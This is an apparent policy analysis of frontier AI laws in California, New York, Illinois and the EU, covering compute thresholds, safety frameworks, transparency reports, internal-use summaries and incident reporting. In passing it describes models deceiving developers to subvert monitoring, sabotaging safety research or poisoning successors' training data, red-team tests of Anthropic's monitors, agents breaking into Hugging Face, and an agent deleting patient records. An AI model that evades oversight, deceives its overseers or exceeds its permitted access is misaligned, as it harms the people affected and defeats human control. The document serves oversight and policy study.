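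Critics worry mainly that a fixed threshold will go out of date. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they objected that, without other measures, the threshold in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, could capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

Compute thresholds can miss efficient frontier models. The California committee listed R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, among modern frontier models. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the one the committee was considering.

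Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, and the student acquires some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes only about 9 × 10^23 operations. In the EU, this student would exceed the 10^23 threshold for the lighter duties but fall far below the threshold for systemic risk. New York's 2025 text would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million, but the 2026 amendment dropped this clause.

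Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A model small enough to run on the machines the worm infects will usually have been trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

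The opposite error, covering models that are no longer at the frontier, will become more common as training runs grow. The California committee cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. This error seems less serious than exempting a dangerous model from reporting, because the state laws require little of smaller frontier developers and a large company has the resources to describe a model that turns out to be ordinary.

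Testing capability directly would avoid both errors in principle. But a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so it wouldn't know in advance whether the law applied. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model. A company could avoid regulation by testing badly, unless the state ran the tests itself. The Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely what a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose, though it may use benchmarks in future. Biden's order defined the models it covered by their dangerous capabilities, but it still needed compute thresholds to make the definition usable.

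California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test based on compute is simple and developers can apply it before training, but it is fairly hard to verify because outsiders usually have to guess the size of a closed model and its training data.

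A compute threshold therefore works reasonably well as a first filter if someone can add dangerous models that fall below it. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating them. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the act covers, but removed that power before passing the bill. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so changing the act's coverage requires new legislation, which could take a year or more while models keep improving.

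### Incident reporting beyond frontier models

California and Illinois encourage, but don't require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their foundation models that aren't frontier models. New York's act doesn't encourage such reports. None of the three states requires reports from companies that have never trained a frontier model, or from businesses that only use one.

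Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York should extend incident reporting beyond frontier models. Their main concern is AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. People had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Training compute doesn't measure how much freedom an agent has, so Matias and Zhang would judge an agent's risk by its autonomy, the setting it works in and the tools it can use.

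Matias and Zhang also want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the organizations that deploy a model. Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers as a scheduling agent, and the agent deletes patient records. The model's developer may never hear about it, so a duty on the developer alone might produce no report. The hospital would know what happened, but might not know whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it or the hospital's own instructions. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards exist for reporting or analyzing AI incidents, and think transparency will be unreliable until someone writes them. They also propose infrastructure to make reporting less burdensome, because they believe the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting.

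The paper describes the RAISE Act as including a cost test and regular audits, but the amended act has neither. The paper's argument about compute still applies because the amendment kept the 10^26 threshold.

The main argument against such an extension is the burden it would impose. The California Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and it removed foundation models below the compute threshold from SB 53 for similar reasons. A duty covering every business that uses an agent could also produce more reports than a small state office could read, most of them about minor faults.

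These objections are weaker for incident reports than for safety frameworks or audits. A company has to write a framework whether or not anything goes wrong, but it would file an incident report only after a serious event, and a high threshold of harm would limit the number of reports. New York's new office may add reporting requirements by regulation, but the act applies only to frontier models, so including smaller ones would probably take another amendment.

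## Published safety frameworks

Company size and training compute determine which developers must have a safety framework, but not which commitments it contains. The first frameworks were voluntary company policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

### From company policy to the Seoul commitments

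In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. The company promises that if a model crosses its threshold, certain safeguards will be in place before it releases the model or trains a stronger one. Some companies also promise to pause if the safeguards aren't ready.

At the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve companies had kept the promise and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

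Publishing a framework did not guarantee that a company would follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Critics could point this out, but no frontier AI law yet made it an offense for a company to break its own framework.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

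- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
- applying mitigations based on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
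- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight.

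None of these items sets a required level of safety. One developer might set its biological threshold at any measurable help to a novice, and another at enabling a novice to make a weapon without other help. Both frameworks would probably satisfy the act, because both describe a threshold. A developer must also describe its approach to third-party assessment, but the act doesn't require it to hire an assessor. No state official has to approve the framework.

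The act requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, so the developer with the low threshold breaks the law if it leaves out its promised safeguards when it releases a model that gives a novice modest help. The more cautious developer therefore takes on more legal risk, because the developer with the high threshold could release the same model without breaking its own rules.

California's SB 53 specifies the kind of harm that a framework must address, and some company policies set a much higher threshold. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 60 people would fall far below that threshold but could meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer with such a policy has to extend it or write another document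 for the state. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Legislators who wanted to set a required level of safety would have had little agreed science to draw on. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models, and that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. Even so, California's approach lets the companies that profit from releasing a model decide how much risk is acceptable.

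### Where New York, Illinois and the EU ask for more

New York lists the same ten subjects, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The state can seek a penalty in court from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a framework containing only generalities might violate the act even if the developer followed it. New York's new office may also make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

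The Illinois act uses California's wording but omits "in detail". Its main addition is a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough.

The EU code of practice comes closer to setting a level of safety. Its signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework meant to ensure that systemic risks are "acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They must create, implement and update the framework, and supply it to the AI Office. "Acceptable" is flexible, but it at least gives officials a basis for arguing that a framework is too weak. "State-of-the-art" should also become more demanding as other companies improve, whereas under SB 53 a developer can fall well behind its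 competitors without breaking the law.

The code binds only companies that sign it, and others can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Mistral AI, which had not kept its Seoul promise. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list.

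### How the published frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0%, for no mention of a practice, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important.

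Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company with the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's provisions.

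| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks through safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the largest gap, perhaps because companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking and other industries. Analyzing AI risk may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

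Many of the weaknesses would make the frameworks hard to enforce. Most companies set thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many also wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, wording that gives a court almost nothing to enforce.

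Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven did not commit to internal audits of AI risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Some frameworks do make precise commitments. Amazon's devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards the company uses. OpenAI set one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement at a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is specific enough for outsiders to debate whether a model has reached it.

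The scores measure documents rather than conduct. A company with excellent internal practices and a short framework would score badly, and the researchers deliberately marked down discretionary language. They acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational and that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which considers more kinds of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A low score doesn't imply a violation of SB 53, since a framework could cover all ten subjects in the California law and still score poorly on the 65 criteria. Some of the frameworks have since changed. Meta's is now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and had reached version 2.1 by October 2026, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

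*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that frameworks vary in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and that their effectiveness remains uncertain. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Cohere explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it considered research on them immature. A large frontier developer could hardly exclude nuclear weapons under SB 53, because the act names them in its definition of catastrophic risk.

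### The freedom to rewrite a framework

All three states let a developer change its framework at any time, even to weaken it. The developer doesn't need permission or have to give advance notice, and it has 30 days after making a material change to publish the change and justify it.

A developer that dropped a safeguard on 1 March could therefore wait until 31 March to tell the public. If it released a model in the meantime, a court might have to decide whether the developer was bound by its new policy or the old one still on its website. The acts don't specify which policy applies or define a "material" modification.

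Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's unilateral pause commitments. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to pause training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. But it said it might lower its requirements if a competitor developed equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small.

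Stelling and colleagues treat the change as an example of how to revise a framework openly, noting that Anthropic published extensive reasoning with it. The change also shows how little SB 53 restricts such revisions. If the Responsible Scaling Policy counted as Anthropic's framework under the act, the company had to publish and justify the change but was free to make it. If only the separate Frontier Compliance Framework counted, the 30-day rule did not apply to the pause commitments. The act's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still have applied, since it isn't limited to the official framework.

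Two other companies, one of them xAI, weakened their frameworks in 2025 without a clear explanation. In its February draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

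Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 defined one threshold for automated AI research as substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

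A company may have good reasons for such edits. It may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or it may have simplified the public text while keeping stricter internal rules. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell these cases from a weakening of the company's commitments. The 30-day rule should help, although the acts don't specify how detailed or convincing a justification must be.

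### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

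OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

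The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its claim, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

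Unclear wording in its framework gives OpenAI only a partial defense. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a statement based on a plausible reading of an unclear sentence might qualify. But the duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised. The act contains no rule for interpreting unclear wording, such as reading it against the company that wrote it.

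The clarification may also have changed OpenAI's framework. If the safety report only explained the existing rule, OpenAI had nothing more to publish. If the report added a condition about autonomy, the addition may have been a material modification, which would require OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification. Even if OpenAI announced a revision with the model, the release might still have broken the earlier version.

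The Midas Project's strongest point is probably that OpenAI could have resolved the ambiguity in advance. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The act lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

### Binding promises and vague wording

California can fine a large developer more easily for breaking a precise promise than a vague one, so a company lawyer reviewing a framework has an obvious reason to replace "will" with "may". A watchdog or the attorney general can also check every number in the document.

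There is still little evidence that SB 53 has had this effect. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their wording before the act became law. They may have anticipated regulation, since legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, but competition or changes in internal practice could also explain the edits. Most of the vague language that Stelling and colleagues criticized also dates from when the frameworks were voluntary. The researchers have kept their scoring method fixed so that they can track changes, and a second round would better show what happened after the promises became binding.

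Vague wording also hurts companies. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law even though OpenAI's sentence was unclear, and a measurable threshold might have let the company respond with a test result. Customers and prospective employees can also compare frameworks. A company that removes a commitment has to justify the change publicly, so it is harder to drop one quietly than it was in 2025.

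Moving firm promises out of the framework may not protect a company either. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general unfair-competition and nuisance laws on its first page. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

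Developers seem to have an incentive to write vague frameworks, and SB 53 does little to counter it beyond requiring them to address all ten subjects. New York's demand for detail and the EU code's "state-of-the-art" standard are better suited to the problem, because they allow officials to object to the framework itself. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the act should go further, Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told the magazine that a stricter law could help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

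## Reports on new models and on internal use

A safety framework describes how a developer intends to assess its models in general. Developers must also report on particular models, even when nothing has gone wrong. The three states rely on public transparency reports and confidential internal-use summaries, while signatories to the EU code of practice send the AI Office a much longer confidential model report.

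### The transparency report

California's SB 53 requires seven items from every frontier developer: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. All of this could fit on one page, and customers would expect most of it in ordinary product documentation.

A large frontier developer's report on a new model must summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps the developer took to follow its safety framework for that model. Outsiders can compare this summary with the promises in the framework, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

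The act doesn't define "summary". A developer might comply by stating that it tested a model for help with biological weapons and that the results stayed below its threshold. It doesn't have to publish scores, describe its methods or name the evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it need only say so. The act encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but doesn't require them.

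The duty applies when a developer "deploys" a new frontier model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count, so a company can send a model to a testing firm without publishing a report. A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. A large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has a good deal of control over when its next report is due. A smaller developer doesn't need a framework and has to interpret the phrase without one.

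A company can use its system card as the transparency report, so it doesn't have to write the same thing twice. But each company can also keep its preferred format, which makes reports harder to compare.

New York and Illinois require the same items. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but doesn't specify which format. From 2027, Illinois requires transparency reports that summarize the assessments a developer made under its safety framework, but it doesn't require a framework until 2028. This gap probably won't matter much, because California already requires large developers to have one.

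### The EU model report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for far more detail than the state laws do, and most of it goes to officials rather than the public.

| | State transparency report (large developers) | EU model report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Deadline | Day of release | Day of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
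| Test results | Summary | All results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Decision to release | Steps taken under the framework | Detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Their available reports, or a justification for not using any |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Only where national security law requires them |

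A signatory also has to describe the model's architecture and training, and explain how it wants the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse to discuss. It must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. The signatory must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. It normally receives the report by the time customers get the model. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 business days. Meanwhile, the signatory must send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape, for example because its written reasoning is harder to follow.

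The greatest difference from California may be in what a company must do after release. A signatory must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its justification for accepting the risks, and must update the report if one of them occurs or if new research shows that its tests were unreliable. For example, if a company gives a released model access to powerful new software tools and this undermines the justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. In California, the company would need to publish a new transparency report only if the change made the model a "substantially modified version", and adding tools might not modify the model.

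A signatory must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with a record of what changed and why. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behavior haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model.

Providers also keep technical documentation, which is separate from the model report and the public summary of training data. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation that most providers of general-purpose models need, and the Commission supplies a standard form for it. Signatories with the most advanced models must also keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and give them to the AI Office on request.

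### One system card under both sets of rules

In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy and explained why its framework therefore didn't require certain safeguards. These statements fit three of California's categories: an assessment, its result, and the steps OpenAI took under its framework. OpenAI also had to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

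The EU would require OpenAI to support the same conclusion with much more evidence. OpenAI would have to explain how it ran and scored the tests, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how people performed on the same tasks. It would also have to attach random samples of the model's work. There is no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but officials could at least examine these samples themselves. OpenAI would also have to state what could undermine its argument, such as evidence that the model can work independently for long periods.

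OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its research team had used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The EU's code requires signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but California does not require this.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Internal use can be risky because companies give their models access to important systems. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors. The public can't observe any of this, and a transparency report isn't due until the company releases the model.

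In California, a developer's safety framework has to cover internal use. For example, a framework might require an assessment before engineers can use a new model throughout the company. The safety team would test whether the model can get around the company's monitoring and write an assessment for management. The company would then send a summary to the state through the secure portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

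The act doesn't specify what the summary must contain. It also refers to "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment during the period may have nothing to send. The framework limits this loophole by requiring assessments, but the developer chooses how often. The developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying Cal OES in writing. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public documents, so it should apply to these summaries too.

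Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may read a developer's internal-use summary. The act requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not these summaries. It lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may share. The annual public report covers only incidents. A developer could therefore send a worrying summary that nobody outside Cal OES sees, and the act wouldn't require Cal OES to respond.

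The New York State Legislature gave officials more control. A developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state's new office agrees. The office may send summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The summaries remain exempt from public records requests, although the exemption cites the wrong section of the act. The office could also clarify what belongs in a summary, because MultiState notes that the act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements".

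Illinois largely follows California on secrecy, but its attorney general's staff may also see the summaries if they have a specific need to know. The wording leaves unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to later updates to it. The duty has no separate start date, so it should begin with the rest of the act in January 2027.

Under the EU code, a signatory covers internal use in the model report rather than in a separate summary. The report is generally due when the signatory puts the model on the market, and by then its engineers may have been using the model for months. The AI Office learns that the model exists from the signatory's earlier notice about the compute threshold, but that notice does not cover how the signatory uses the model.

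### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper partly because neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what to disclose about internal use. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for tasks that materially shape its own research, development or infrastructure, such as generating training data or testing other models. Public models used this way also count, because a public chatbot becomes much riskier when it can also edit the code that trains its successor.

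The paper proposes questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer would disclose whether its models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and roughly how many employees can use them. Recognizing that companies may not want to answer every question, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four:

- What worrying behavior does the company monitor for, and how will it respond?
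- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models in important areas?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review is especially useful because the answer can be a number that officials can track over time. If the share reviewed by humans fell from 80% to 20% within a year, officials would know that mistakes or sabotage had become more likely to reach the next model unnoticed. A developer could write an acceptable California summary without including this number.

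Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer regular reports to a section in each system card, because a company may use models for research that isn't connected to any particular release. A fixed schedule is also easier to enforce, because reporting after significant changes relies on companies to notice and admit them. If little has changed, a short report could mostly confirm the previous one.

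Outside reviewers can find problems that a company doesn't know about and therefore can't report. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered METR's questions for these reviews. In May 2026, METR published the first assessment of internal-use risk across several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

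### Redaction and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. A precise description of a monitoring system could help a thief, or a misaligned model, avoid it. The share of computing power a company devotes to internal models might reveal its research strategy, and news of a sudden increase could push competitors to automate their own research faster.

Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers. Training methods that shape a model's behavior are usually fairly safe to describe, they say, but details of the safeguards that catch violations may expose weaknesses. Companies can also delay publication or replace exact figures with broad measures. Some already publish such information. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from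 Claude Mythos Preview, and that it set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely inside the company.

All three state laws let a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as these concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns companies that excessive redaction may make their disclosures less effective. California's act doesn't require a developer to show officials the full text, so officials may struggle to tell whether a redaction is necessary. Independent auditors in Illinois will be able to see unredacted documents from 2028, and the AI Office already receives model reports almost entirely unredacted.

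Confidential filing seems to address worries about competitors well, and worries about attackers reasonably well if the agency protects the documents. An office holding detailed descriptions of several companies' defenses would be an attractive target for hackers. Confidential filing does less to address the fear of embarrassment. As Charnock and colleagues concede, it can keep a poor safety practice out of the news but can't stop a regulator from objecting to the practice. A company that wants to avoid such objections might examine its practices less closely. SB 53 may add to this temptation, because a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to report.

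California could require much more detail in internal-use summaries without making any of it public, because only a few officials read the summaries and the law already obliges those officials to protect them. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't justify the state's minimal requirements.

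## Incident reports

Unlike safety frameworks and model reports, which cover dangers that a developer expects, an incident report covers something that has already gone wrong. It may be the first sign that a framework didn't work. California began requiring developers to report incidents in January 2026. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in.

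### What counts as an incident

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
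- a frontier model using deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.

Every category of reportable incident except deception requires actual harm. An analysis published by the California Legislature says late changes to the bill narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". One injury is enough if it results from stolen model weights or loss of control, but a catastrophic risk has to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

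If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and offer them for sale online, the developer can't get the copies back, and a buyer could remove the model's safeguards. Yet the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it results in an injury, when a warning is much less useful.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, and Illinois built its law on the same template. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of victims, and a breach of fundamental-rights law counts even if nobody is injured. But this definition also requires harm to have occurred, so it excludes most near misses.

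### Deadlines and when the clock starts

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
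| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The EU code gives developers less time to report a cyberattack than a death. The difference is understandable because an attack may still be spreading, while it can take longer to find out whether a model contributed to someone's death.

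California's 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, and an event must fit one of the four categories to count as a critical safety incident. The rule therefore leaves the gap in the stolen-weights example. A developer that learned of a buyer's plan to attack a hospital with the stolen model would have strong reason to call the police, but the rule might not require it to.

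The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, but does not define discovery. The EU code counts from when a signatory becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Governor Hochul's terms for signing the New York bill counted from the developer's "determination" that a critical safety incident had occurred (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

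Suppose an automatic monitor flags strange behavior on 1 March, an engineer reads the alert on 5 March, and a review concludes on 25 March that the model was deceiving its developer. California's deadline could be 16 March, 20 March or 9 April, depending on which event counts as discovery. Under Hochul's terms, New York's deadline would be 28 March. New York's limit is much shorter, but it could expire after California's if the company's review were slow.

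Organizations often delay reporting cyberattacks because they are waiting for the right moment or aren't sure how serious the attack is, according to GovCIO Media's *A Common Cyberattack Mistake Is Not Reporting Quickly Enough*. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery has no effect if nobody notices the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has less to report.

### What the report contains and who reads it

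According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a California incident report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, list the safeguards that failed or describe its plans to fix them. The model's name is not a separate item. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

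Morrison Foerster notes that New York asks for the same four items. Under Hochul's terms, if an unrelated company has modified a developer's model, the developer may also describe the limits of its knowledge. This is sensible for open-weight models, whose developers often can't see what users do with them.

The EU code requires much more. A signatory must describe the chain of events, the harm and the people affected, its response, and the actions it recommends to officials. It must eventually provide a root-cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

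According to Cal OES, members of the public in California can also report critical safety incidents through the confidential portal that developers use. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Reports from the public could be valuable because someone harmed by an AI agent may notice the damage before the developer does.

Before Cal OES or the attorney general passes an incident report to another government body, it must weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The act doesn't require either of them to warn other developers with the same weakness. The public will see only the anonymized annual reports, which start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

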